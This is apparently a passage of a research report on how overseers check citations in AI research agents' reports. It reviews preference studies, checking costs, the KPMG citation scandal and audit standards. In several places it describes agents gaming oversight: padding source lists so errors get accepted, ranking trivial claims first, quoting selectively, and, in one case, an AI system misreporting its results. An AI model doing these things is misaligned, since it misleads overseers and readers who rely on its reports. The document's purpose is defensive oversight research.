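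| Number of contradicting claim-citation pairs | not significant | – |

The last three rows come from a smaller analysis of 780 conversations. A language model split each answer into claim-citation pairs, read the cited pages and labelled each pair as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Human experts checked some of the labels. Answers with more irrelevant pairs also tended to win. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users generally want more citations and do not distinguish irrelevant ones from those that support the claim.

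That goes a little too far. A unit on the normalised scale isn't one citation, so the similar coefficients don't show that an irrelevant citation is worth as much as a good one. Many of the irrelevant pairs were also close to relevant. The examples the researchers looked at included pages loosely related to the claim and claims that differed subtly from the page. The Eastmere sentence about free buses would have been hard to classify under this scheme, because the council's evaluation is on topic but covers only weekday mornings. Users who miss a mistake like that could still notice a link to an unrelated page.

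The lack of a detected effect for contradicting pairs could mean that users caught some of the contradictions and marked the answers down. But if contradictions were rare, 780 conversations may have been too few to show an effect.

### Length, quality and preference

Longer answers usually contain more claims, so they have more places for citations. If people like long answers, some of the apparent effect of citation count could be due to length. Miroyan and colleagues seem to have estimated the coefficients for length and citations separately. They controlled for both together when they recalculated the systems' scores, but that does not show how much of the 0.209 is due to length.

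An earlier analysis by Arena used about 7,000 votes from the first weeks of the project. Estimated separately, the coefficients were 0.255 for length and 0.234 for citations. When the analysts included length, citation count and types of source together, only length and citation count remained significant. So length may explain some of the preference for citations, but not all of it. Miroyan and colleagues do not describe a similar test for irrelevant pairs. A longer answer is likely to have more pairs of every kind, so length may explain more of the 0.27 coefficient for irrelevant pairs.

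Answer quality is harder to rule out. When a search goes well, a system may find more pages and also write a better answer. The user would then be voting for the better answer, not for the number of citations. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational and note that citation count may correlate with accuracy or coverage. The system scores don't solve this problem because they measure how good a system is on average, not how well it answered a particular question.

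Voting for an answer is also not the same as trusting it. Someone planning a holiday might choose the answer with twelve links because it gives them more pages to browse, without believing it any more. In *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference*, King, Miroyan and Wu suggest that references make an answer feel grounded even if nobody clicks on them. That would fit Petty and Cacioppo's theory, but the votes do not show who clicked or why they voted as they did.

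Citation count mattered most when users asked for an analysis, and had no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. Research agents' output is closer to analysis. The average answer had only about four to seven citations, depending on the type of request, so most of the evidence concerns lists far shorter than a research report's.

Users did not judge answers by citation count alone. Perplexity's top reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than the version without reasoning and scored at least as well. Miroyan and colleagues think that reasoning models filter out irrelevant pages. A developer's model could therefore cite fewer sources and still win votes if its answers improved enough. These votes can also serve as training data, as a later section discusses.

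Which sources an answer cites seems to matter less than how many it cites. With citation count held constant, users slightly preferred answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disliked those that cited Wikipedia. These coefficients were all about 0.07 or smaller, and in Arena's earlier analysis no source type remained significant once length and citation count were included. This is weak evidence against the idea that references persuade mainly through authority. But all academic journals were in one group, so the analysis could not show whether a famous journal impresses people more than an obscure one.

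### Why the two studies can disagree

Ding and colleagues found little benefit from extra citations, but Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more citations tended to win. Both results could be right, because the studies asked people to do different things.

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rated one answer at a time, and each participant always saw the same number of citations. Someone who always gets one citation may not think of it as few. On Search Arena, an answer with three links can appear beside one with nine, so users can easily see the difference. The number of citations may matter more when people compare answers than when they judge each on its own. That would make source count a bigger problem for preference raters, who compare reports, than for readers who see only one report.

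The answers also differed in length. In the experiment they were at most three sentences long, so one citation could seem to cover everything. Search Arena's answers averaged 168 words for factual questions and 393 for analysis, and one link in a 393-word answer leaves most of it visibly without a source. Extra citations there can make more of the answer appear supported, whereas in the experiment they added support for the same few sentences. This difference matters for research reports, which can have a long source list because they cite a source for every claim or because they attach five links to each of a few claims.

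The votes may also mix the effect of having any citations with the effect of having more of them. If some of the answers on Search Arena had no citations, part of the coefficient would come from the difference between none and a few, where Ding and colleagues found most of the gain. We cannot tell from a single coefficient whether the tenth citation helps as much as the first.

The experiment and the votes may not conflict. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from extra citations, and the correlation in the votes could arise because better answers have more sources. The experiment is better evidence about cause because it used random assignment, but the votes are closer to how people use these systems.

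### Ten sources against fifty

Neither study compared ten sources with fifty in a full report, and extrapolating from them gives very different answers depending on how trust is assumed to grow. Ding and colleagues' averages imply a gain of 0.07 points out of 10 if every fivefold increase adds the same amount of trust, so that going from ten sources to fifty has the same effect as going from one to five. If each additional source adds the same amount instead, the gain would be about 0.67 points, nearly twice the effect of the first citation. Both estimates are also uncertain because the original result has a wide margin of error.

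More sources could even reduce trust. *“Top 10” reasons* reports that adding mildly favourable reasons to very strong ones made a message less persuasive, apparently because people average the reasons instead of adding them up. A reader who skims a list of fifty sources might also average them, and so think less of ten excellent papers listed among forty blogs. This could happen only if the reader looks at what is on the list, because the number of sources alone doesn't show their quality.

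An experiment could settle much of this by showing people the same research report with either ten or fifty sources. The wording and the set of cited claims would stay the same, and only the number of sources per claim would change. Half of the reports would contain a serious error that readers could find by checking the original ten sources. The forty extra sources would be sound for some readers and irrelevant for others. Each reader would see one report, decide whether to accept it, and be paid for deciding correctly, while the researchers recorded which sources the reader opened. Another group would see both versions side by side, to test whether comparison makes the number of sources matter more.

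Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose half of readers accept the inaccurate report when it lists ten sources, and 55% accept it when it lists fifty. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 1,560 readers for each version. Testing accurate and inaccurate reports at both list lengths would take over 6,000 people, before adding the irrelevant sources or the side-by-side group. That is somewhat more than Li and Aral recruited, but a company that runs a popular research agent could easily reach that number.

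The most informative result would be how often readers accept inaccurate reports with forty irrelevant sources added. If they accepted these clearly more often than the same reports with ten sources, an agent could get more of its mistakes accepted just by padding the list. If only sound additions raised acceptance, readers would be responding to something about the sources themselves, and the record of which ones they opened would help show whether they had read them or only recognised the names.

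## How much checking a long source list needs, and how much it gets

An overseer who does not want to judge a report by the length of its source list has to open the sources. The time this takes depends on how many claim-citation pairs the report contains and how long each takes to check.

### Checking one pair

Checking a pair takes six steps. The table shows each step for the Eastmere sentence about free buses and document A, the council's own evaluation.

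| Step | In the Eastmere example | What makes it take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the claim | Work out that the sentence claims an 18% fall in all car traffic in the town centre | More claims, or sentences that combine several |
| Open the source | Find the council's evaluation online | More sources, paywalls, vague references |
| Find the passage | Look for the 18% figure | Longer sources, looser paraphrase |
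| Read the context | Notice that the council counted cars only on weekday mornings | Longer or more technical sources |
| Judge | Decide that a weekday-morning count does not support a claim about all traffic | More pairs, harder subjects |
| Record | Note the verdict and the passage | More pairs |

If an agent adds another source to an existing claim, the checker has to repeat every step except the first. If the agent cites the same document for a second claim, the checker doesn't have to reopen it but still has to find and read a different passage.

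A claim with several citations can need a judgement on the sources together as well as on each one. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), annotators first set aside statements that were not worth verifying, then judged whether each citation fully supported, partly supported or did not support its statement. Where a statement had several citations, they also judged whether the sources together supported it, since a sentence about two benefits of cycling may take one benefit from each source.

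Looking for a supporting passage takes longest when it isn't there, because the checker has to keep reading until confident that it is missing. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a set of test questions for research agents, required annotators to mark the exact words in a document that supported each clue in a question. If the support was inadequate, annotators had to search the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up. An overseer who only wants to know whether the cited page supports a claim can skip the web search, but still has to go through the page. So a report with many bad citations will usually take longer to check than a good report with the same number of citations.

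The wording of a claim also affects how long it takes to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) timed 31 crowd workers as they checked whether a sentence's citations fully supported it. Sentences that only paraphrased their sources took over 40% longer to check than direct quotations, and sentences from the system that was slowest to check took three times as long. That system gave more citations per sentence (3.1, compared with 1.2 for quotations), which may explain part of the difference. But Google's Gemini gave only one citation per sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than the paraphrases. The workers mostly saw short extracts, so these times leave out much of the work of finding a passage in a long document.

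### Minutes per citation

Two measurements come fairly close to the overseer's task, and they differ by a factor of about a hundred.

The faster one comes from *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails* (2026). Two annotators with fact-checking experience each went through 20 complete runs of research agents, which averaged 155 actions and 286 claims per run. One pass through all 20 took 25 to 50 hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per item. An overseer will rarely work that fast, because the annotators had the web pages ready and over a third of the items were agent actions, not claims. Even at this speed, a single run took 1.25 to 2.5 hours.

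The slower one comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), in which experts spent more than 400 hours verifying 944 claims from 20 research reports, or about 25 minutes per claim. That total includes three later rounds in which the experts reviewed the verdicts of AI checkers. The first round took about two-thirds of the time, or roughly 17 minutes per claim. These experts had a harder job than an overseer who grades citations, because they compared each claim with the wider scientific literature and not just with the source cited for it.

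Neither study timed someone who opens each cited source from scratch and checks only whether it supports the claim. Five minutes per pair is an assumption that falls between the two measurements. The table shows how long checking a report with 60 pairs would take at each rate.

| Rate | Time per item | Time for 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators with the pages ready | 10–20 seconds | 10–20 minutes |
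| Assumed rate for an overseer | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| Experts checking against the wider literature | about 25 minutes | about 25 hours |

An agent writes such a report in minutes. At the assumed rate, an overseer who checked every pair would finish one or two reports a day.

The total also depends on how many different sources the 60 pairs involve. Suppose that opening a source and getting to know it takes two of the five minutes, and checking the pair takes the other three. Sixty pairs from 60 sources then take five hours, while 60 pairs from 20 sources take three hours and 40 minutes. Padding adds the most work for the least information. Twenty claims with one source each take an hour and 40 minutes to check, but the same claims take eight hours and 20 minutes if the agent attaches five different sources to each.

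Checking a single claim can also take hours, however few sources it has. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case involving The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. It reported that it had made training more efficient, although its own results showed that training used more computing resources. Outside evaluators noticed the contradiction and spent hours tracing it through code and logs, which was almost as much work as doing the research themselves.

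### What people check in practice

In ordinary use, people check far less than this. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates asked nine AI systems questions and judged whether the answers were accurate. The researchers did not mention references to them. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates for references, at about 22% and 12%. Yet satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen.

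Ouyang and Narechania suggest that users accepted answers because they sounded plausible. They may be right, but satisfaction is a poor measure of misplaced trust. One question asked why leaves change colour in autumn, which a student may be able to judge without opening a source. Twelve students are also too few to compare nine systems reliably. The low rates of checking are still striking because the students were asked to judge accuracy, which gave them more reason to check than most users have.

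In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 people with technical expertise use answer engines, search tools that write an answer and cite sources for it. In 90-minute sessions, each participant used Google and one of three answer engines: Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat. They asked questions from their own field and then questions about public debates, such as whether zoos should exist. Some debate questions leaned towards the participant's opinion and others against it.

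| Average per question | Sources hovered over | Sources clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| Answer engines | 2.0–2.1 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Answer engines, debate question leaning towards the participant's view | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Answer engines, debate question leaning against it | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The gap between Google and the answer engines is smaller than it looks. The answer engines displayed only about four sources per question, and participants hovered over roughly half of them. People also have to click on Google's results to read much, while an answer engine gives them an answer directly.

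More worryingly, participants clicked on more than three times as many sources when a debate question went against their opinion as when it matched their opinion. The answer engines also tended to take the side implied by the question, so participants did the least checking on answers they already agreed with. An overseer with a preferred conclusion could easily do the same.

These participants had good reason to check, since all 21 complained of citations that did not match the text, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had encouraged them to click on links. Still, one participant described going to the website to compare notes as "an additional step which no one wants to do". People probably check less often in everyday use, given the 1% click rate for Google's AI Overviews. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people hovered over a citation in about one in ten of the answers that had citations.

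All these figures are for fairly short answers. People may take more care with a long report, especially if they have to sign off on it. But someone who opened one source in a report with 60 pairs, each with a different source, would have checked less than 2% of the pairs.

### The KPMG report

Professional review can also fail. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how organisations around the world serve their customers, much of it about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Its 45 citations were for case studies of particular companies and public bodies.

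GPTZero, which sells software that detects AI-written text and faulty citations, made the errors public in June 2026 in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. An automated search had picked out the KPMG report, and GPTZero's citation checker flagged most of the references. An in-house expert then tried to match each reference to a real document and compared the documents with the case studies.

Only five of the 45 references were accurate. 28 seemed to point to real documents but had altered titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague for the software or the expert to match to anything. So most were not fabricated in the strict sense.

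The contents of the documents were a bigger problem. Of the 33 sources the expert could identify, 12 supported the case study, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. KPMG described the East Japan Railway Company as using AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions, but cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. Another case study relied on an article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN in which the "agents" were humans.

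Only one of the five accurate references led to a source that supported its case study. Two led to sources that partly supported theirs, and two led to sources that did not. One of the last two was an article about the bank UBS that does not describe AI agents. According to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*, UBS told the Financial Times that KPMG's claims about it were "factually incorrect". A reviewer who only confirmed that each reference existed would have accepted this one.

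KPMG already had a rule that should have caught these errors. A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026) said the firm expects its staff to use "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". KPMG took the report down and opened an investigation. GPTZero suspects that nobody at the firm had double-checked the citations, but it has no direct evidence, and it profits when people worry about faulty citations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI's involvement remains unconfirmed. The strongest evidence that review failed is that Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and the NHS disputed KPMG's descriptions of them in the case studies, as UBS had.

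Checking all 45 citations would have taken less than four hours at five minutes per pair. The references had no web addresses, so it would really have taken longer, but that is still little work for a report published worldwide.

### Ways to reduce the work

Readers may need to check only the claims that matter to them. A neighbouring town thinking of copying Eastmere's free buses needs to know about traffic and cost, and can ignore the history of the bus company. If its decision depends on six pairs out of 60, checking them takes half an hour.

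This is good advice for someone making a particular decision. It is less useful to an overseer who rewards reports in training, because the agent learns from the score for the whole report, including claims that nobody checked. The claims that matter can also be the hardest to verify. Huang and colleagues followed this strategy by having experts check about 40 important or risky claims per report. The experts had published in the relevant fields, chose the reports they felt most confident about, and knew that they had to pass hidden tests to be paid in full. They still judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden test claims correctly. Since 120 of those claims were false, the experts must have missed at least a quarter of the false ones, and may have missed nearly half.

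The experts had to decide whether claims were true, which is harder than deciding whether a cited source supports them. People seem to be more consistent on the narrower question. Two evaluators for *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, judged 100 claims against their cited sources and reached an agreement of 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that overseers will get more reliable results if they check only whether the cited source supports each claim, although two people can agree and both be wrong.

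A reader can also stop at the first source that fully supports a claim. If only one of five sources does, a reader who opens them in random order will open three on average before stopping, but if none does, the reader has to open all five. Padding therefore adds the most work for claims that should fail the check. Stopping early is also risky, because a reader who opened the newspaper story about Eastmere first would never learn about the weekday mornings.

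Readers can also share the work of checking, but most reports by research agents have only one reader. If 100 readers each opened one of 45 sources at random, they would together open about 89% of them. If only 1% of readers open a source, the same coverage takes 10,000 readers, which a widely read report might have. But readers do not choose at random, and a reader who finds a bad citation has no easy way to warn the others. The KPMG report was public for more than seven months before GPTZero published its findings. In that time, several trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered it and repeated some of its claims.

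Software can do some of the checking. AI checkers helped Huang and colleagues' experts, whose accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9% after they reviewed the checkers' verdicts and reasons over three rounds. In the first round, when an expert had been right and the AI checker was wrong, the expert kept the right answer 83% of the time. But when both had been wrong, which happened for 11% of the hidden claims, the experts never corrected the mistake. Neither people nor software can check a citation if they cannot tell which document it refers to, as with the 12 vague references in the KPMG report.

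## What to require of a report before auditing it

An overseer can send back a report whose references are as vague as KPMG's before reading any of its claims. Other rules, set in advance, can make the agent do some of the work that would otherwise fall to the checker. Here is how the Eastmere claim might look in a report that follows such rules, with the details again invented:

> Claim 3 (the recommendation depends on it): Weekday-morning car traffic in the centre of Eastmere was 18% lower in the first year of free buses.
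>
> Source: town council evaluation, page 14: "Weekday-morning car counts in the centre were 18% lower than in the previous year."
>
> Conflicting evidence: university traffic sensors, page 3: "Weekday-morning car traffic fell by 6%."
>
> Consulted but not relied on: a newspaper story and a magazine article, both based on the council's press release.

This claim is narrower than the original sentence. With the passage beside it, a reader would notice at once if the claim covered all traffic or attributed the whole fall to the buses. But an agent can fill in every line of this form without making the report easier to check, so the overseer also needs to know how to recognize when that has happened.

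### One source and one passage per claim

A report that cites one source per claim instead of three leaves the checker a third as many claim-source pairs to grade. Quoting the relevant passage or giving its location saves more time, especially for bad citations, because the checker doesn't have to search the source for it.

Some claims need two sources. The agent can split such a claim or state what each source contributes. A second source is worth the extra check if it has its own evidence, such as the university's sensor readings.

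*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a strict version of this rule, used to assess the work of AI agents. Every claim comes with an evidence type and a locator that gives the exact place to look. A program compares exact claims, such as a savings goal of $20,000, with the stored value. Claims that need interpretation go to a checker that receives only the claim and the cited passage. If the system can't retrieve the cited source, it rejects the claim.

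A checker can work quickly from the quoted passage alone, but the agent chooses where that passage begins and ends. An agent could accurately quote the council as finding that car counts "were 18% lower" and still mislead the reader by leaving out the words about weekday mornings. Requiring the whole surrounding paragraph makes this harder, and the overseer can open a few of the documents to see what comes before and after.

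A locator can also point to the right number in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers in papers written by research agents. In 47 of the claims that annotators labelled, the number came from the wrong source. A language model given the same evidence as the annotators accepted 19 of these as traceable.

An agent can also comply by changing the claim to fit the passage. In one case from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a program had to replace an unsupported claim about ambiance with a sentence from the source, and it chose one about the menu. The source supported the new sentence, but readers who wanted to know about the ambiance learned nothing about it. Deleting an unsupported claim can also remove correct information, as happened in another case where the claim contained both a correct detail and an unsupported date.

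### Which claims matter, and what counts against them

If an agent ranks its claims by how much the conclusion depends on them, the overseer can check the most important ones first without having to work out which they are. The overseer can also ask for better evidence for those claims. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests a prompt that requires agents to back "conclusion-critical claims" with primary sources or independent, reliable evidence, and to qualify or leave out claims that have only weak, outdated or conflicting evidence.

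An agent can easily cheat by ranking well-sourced but unimportant claims at the top. An overseer can catch this by crossing out the top claims and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. If it does, the agent ranked the wrong claims highest.

*FactReview* (2026), a system that helps people review scientific papers, lists flawed claims first, then questioned, unverified and supported ones. A language model judges the evidence, and a program assigns the labels by fixed rules. This order saves a reviewer even more time. But a research agent has little reason to label its own claims as flawed, so a separate system should do the sorting.

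Conflicting evidence is different because the checker may never come across it. Someone who opens every cited source can find all the bad citations and still not learn that the agent ignored a study with the opposite result. Rasheed and colleagues point to an earlier audit, DeepTRACE, in which research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debate questions. An overseer can start by asking for conflicting evidence in the agent's instructions. In one of the prompts for their experiments, Singha Roy and colleagues tell the agent to state the conditions under which a result held and, where documents disagree, to "say so explicitly rather than choosing a side silently".

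*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) uses a ledger to record whether the evidence for each claim supports it, contradicts it, is missing or is mixed. Only supported claims can stay in the draft unchanged. An agent can still meet a requirement to report conflicting evidence by mentioning a weak objection, or by writing that "some studies disagree" without naming any. The overseer should therefore require a source and passage for conflicting evidence too, and search independently for evidence against the one or two most important claims.

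### Sources relied on and sources only consulted

A separate list of sources the agent consulted but did not rely on shows how widely it searched, without adding pairs to check. The agent can also put the newspaper story about Eastmere there instead of citing it after the claim.

An agent could fill the second list with pages it never opened. An auditor can check this quickly against a log of the pages it did open. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that reads up to 100 papers per topic and cites only papers it has retrieved from a scholarly database, read in full and logged. In the paper's audit, systems without this kind of retrieval hallucinated up to 21% of their references.

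The log is more reliable if the agent can't edit it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) does this for experimental results. The system keeps a register of every value its experiments produced, which the writing agent can read but not change. If a number in the abstract or results matches nothing in the register, the system rejects the whole document.

A log can't show whether the agent relied on a page it opened, and rules about reference lists can make reliance even harder to judge. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the report writer has to cite every paper on its reference list. This keeps the list tidy, but it also gives the writer a reason to cite papers it doesn't need. A list of consulted sources removes that pressure.

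### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

Rasheed and colleagues propose the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard as a way to measure whether a report meets demands like these. It starts from the principle that independent reviewers should be able to verify an agent's claims with much less effort than it took to produce them. This makes more sense if the comparison is with the effort a person would need to do the research, because verifying a report with much less effort than the agent used is nearly impossible when the agent writes it in minutes.

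The reviewers work from the report, its cited sources and a provenance graph, which records how each claim came from its sources. The graph stores source excerpts, reasoning steps and claims, with links showing whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. In the graph for the original Eastmere sentence, reviewers could see that the step from the council's evaluation to the claim of an 18% fall wrongly treats weekday mornings as typical of all traffic.

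The standard has four measures. The scores in the last column are for an invented report with 20 claims.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to their sources | 18 of 20 claims = 0.90 |
| Provenance soundness | Share of claim-citation pairs in which the source supports the claim | 18 of 24 pairs = 0.75 |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of the conflicts between sources that the report discloses | 1 of 4 conflicts = 0.25 |
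| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim, from a representative sample | 6 minutes |

For soundness, each pair gets a score *v* from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim. A pair counts as sound if its score is above a threshold, τ, which depends on the field:

provenance soundness = number of pairs with *v* > τ ÷ number of pairs

Soundness has an advantage over source count because irrelevant citations lower it. If an agent adds 20 irrelevant citations to 20 good ones, soundness falls from 1.0 to 0.5. But adding 20 reprints of one press release instead would leave soundness at 1.0, since each reprint contains the claim.

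The other measures also have weaknesses. An agent can raise coverage by attaching some source to every claim, so Rasheed and colleagues pair it with soundness. Contradiction transparency counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never looks for opposing evidence has nothing to disclose. Audit effort is the hardest to fake because it depends on how long real people take to do the audit. Rasheed and colleagues also suggest counting the steps and sources behind each claim as an easier substitute, but that would reward an agent for leaving steps out.

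The paper proposes the standard but does not test it on real reports. In a worked example meant only to illustrate the formulas, an ordinary report scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while one with a provenance graph scores 1.0 on all three.

Rasheed and colleagues answer several objections. To the objection that ordinary activity logs are enough, they reply that logs record an agent's actions but not its reasoning from the evidence to its conclusion. That is true, but if the agent writes the graph's reasoning steps, they may be a plausible story composed afterwards. To the objection that graphs cost too much, they reply by citing systems in which graphs made agents cheaper to run and more successful. Those graphs helped agents complete tasks, so we can infer little from them about how much time a graph would save a person checking a report.

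An overseer could measure that directly by corrupting some of the claims in a finished report and checking whether auditors find more of the corrupted claims when they also have the agent's research records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes this method, which would work for any of the requirements in this section.

### What happens when developers change the form

Some developers have built similar rules into their systems. *REPORT-OPS* (2026) tests a gate that blocks unsupported claims in reports on the operation of large computer systems. The gate raised the precision of claim support from 40.6% to 90.1%, while the share of reports that passed a general quality test fell from 70.4% to 68.6%. The gain far outweighs the loss, although machine records are much easier to match to a claim than web pages are.

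*Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a system that ties every assertion to a snippet of 120 characters, or about 20 words. Its hallucination rate was 21.7%, compared with 25.9% for a system that criticised and revised its own drafts. With only 38 and 34 outputs, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). The snippets still showed readers where to look, but they implied the claims no more strongly than the other system's evidence did. The paper attributes this to the claims being broad conclusions, which a short snippet can rarely support alone.

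The most relevant test for research reports is CLAIMPROBE, an audit from *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026). It splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures how many claims are hallucinated or attributed to the wrong source, how well the report handles its citations, and how many of the necessary facts it includes. Strong systems left out key evidence and misattributed claims even when their scores on ordinary grading rubrics stayed the same.

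Wu then built a new report writer, CLAIMWRITER, which extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from claims already linked to their sources. Wu put it into three existing research systems and changed nothing else. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the reports included 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the necessary facts, while overall quality stayed largely the same. With a reduction of that size, a system that had hallucinated 20% of its claims would hallucinate between 4% and 8%.

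Since the searching stayed the same, much of the original problem must have arisen during the writing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by tracing errors through AI-Q, a research system made up of several agents. The orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of those were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. An overseer who can't change how an agent searches may therefore still gain a lot by changing how it writes. However, Wu designed both the writer and the audit around source-linked claims, so repeating Wu's result with a different audit would be useful.

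### The XCIENTIST audit

Wang and colleagues looked at whether better records make claims easier to verify. Their system, XCIENTIST, reviews literature, proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. It stores passages from its sources along with the conditions under which each finding held, and links them to its later designs and experiments.

They compared its records with those of three other research systems on three computing problems. A language model extracted the main claims each system had accepted, looked for the evidence behind them within a fixed budget, and labelled each claim as supported, mismatched with its evidence, or unverifiable. A claim is mismatched if it presents a finding from restricted conditions as general, so the original Eastmere sentence would be a mismatch. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, later searched for more evidence on all 198 unverifiable records.

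| System | Records | Unverifiable in first audit | Mismatched in first audit | Mismatched after wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 7.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 41.8% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 50.5% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 58.6% | 5.4% | 14.4% |

(The two columns of mismatches add up Wang and colleagues' separate counts. A claim can appear in more than one record.)

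In the first audit, XCIENTIST's main advantage was that its claims could be checked. EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches, but half of its records were unverifiable. The wider search found support for 135 of the 198 unverifiable records, so missing evidence usually did not mean a claim was wrong. But for the three other systems, about one unverifiable record in five turned out to be a mismatch, which an overseer would have missed by treating unverifiable records as probably fine.

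People reviewed only 20 selected records. They kept 14 of the automated labels and changed the other six to "supported", five of them after recovering missing run records or results. The sixth was an apparent mismatch, which the reviewers resolved by clarifying what the system had attributed to the literature. This suggests the automated audit was too strict, if anything. However, the reviewers could use evidence the language model had not seen, so the 70% agreement is a poor measure of the model's judgement.

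The comparison also has larger weaknesses. Each system made different claims, and XCIENTIST's developers designed the audit. They did not test which part of their system made the difference. Many of the records concern code and experiments, which most research reports don't contain. Claims about earlier literature are the closest equivalent to ordinary citations. Among records of such claims, XCIENTIST left 12 of 103 unverifiable, compared with 34 of 59 for the other systems combined. So its advantage remains for literature claims, though the numbers are small.

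### Whether to limit the number of sources

Limiting a report's length or number of sources reduces the work of checking it in proportion to the material removed. It also makes a later audit more informative, because finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence about a long report than about a short one. An agent can get around the limit by packing several claims into one sentence, citing one long review article for everything, or dropping citations while keeping the claims. The overseer should therefore limit the number of claims instead of the number of words, and require a source for each claim.

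The main objection to limiting the number of sources is that it hides relevant evidence. This is a serious problem, since an agent that has to cut fifty sources to ten may keep the ten that agree with its conclusion.

There is some evidence that a report can be both stricter and more complete. CLAIMWRITER reduced hallucination and included more of the necessary facts, and the systems it improved had already been leaving out key evidence. More searching doesn't guarantee better citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues found that the factual accuracy of citations fell by about 42% as the number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, rose from 2 to 150. That is a reason not to reward searching for its own sake, but it doesn't justify discarding good sources the agent has already found.

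The objection rules out a simple cap on the whole list. If the Eastmere report could cite only one source on traffic, the agent might keep the council's evaluation and drop the university's sensors, the one source that would change a reader's mind. Dropping the newspaper and the magazine would lose nothing. A better rule limits each claim to one supporting source by default, allows more if they have independent evidence, and exempts conflicting evidence. The list of consulted sources can be any length if nobody rewards the agent for making it longer.

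Even this rule does not suit a systematic review, which is supposed to cover every relevant study. For such a review, the overseer should ask for the agent's criteria for including studies and check whether it followed them. For other reports, an overseer who is unsure whether a limit is too tight can run the agent on the same question with and without the limit, and see whether any conflicting evidence appears only in the report written without it.

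## How to grade a citation, and how often current systems fail

Graders need a fixed set of questions to ask about each cited source and a name for each way a citation can fail. Otherwise, one grader may use "bad citation" to mean a broken link, while another uses it for a claim that slightly overstates its source. Published failure rates range from zero to over 90%, partly because researchers have counted different things.

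### Six questions, in order

| Question | Grade if the answer is no | Example, for the claim about Eastmere's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Fabricated | The council never published an evaluation |
| Does the link open? | Dead link | The council moved the evaluation to a new address |
| Is it the work named? | Misidentified | The link opens an evaluation of cycle lanes |
| Does it address the claim? | Irrelevant | The evaluation covers passenger numbers and never mentions cars |
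| Does it support the claim as worded? | Overstated or contradicted | It counted cars only on weekday mornings, or it found that traffic rose |
| Is it fit to establish the claim? | Unfit source | A newspaper repeats a figure from a press release |

A claim-citation pair gets the grade for the first question it fails, or "supported" if it passes all six. This order saves expert time because the early questions are mostly clerical, while the later ones require reading the source and sometimes knowing the field.

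A grader clicks the link first and, if it fails, checks whether the work exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They call the address stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it doesn't. A grader should also search for the title, because an agent can invent an address for a real paper. If the paper turns up elsewhere, the citation has a dead link but isn't fabricated.

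The grader compares the title, authors and year to confirm that the page is the work named in the citation. The identifier alone is not enough. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an evaluation of references to 931 papers in which the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, was consistently the least accurate field.

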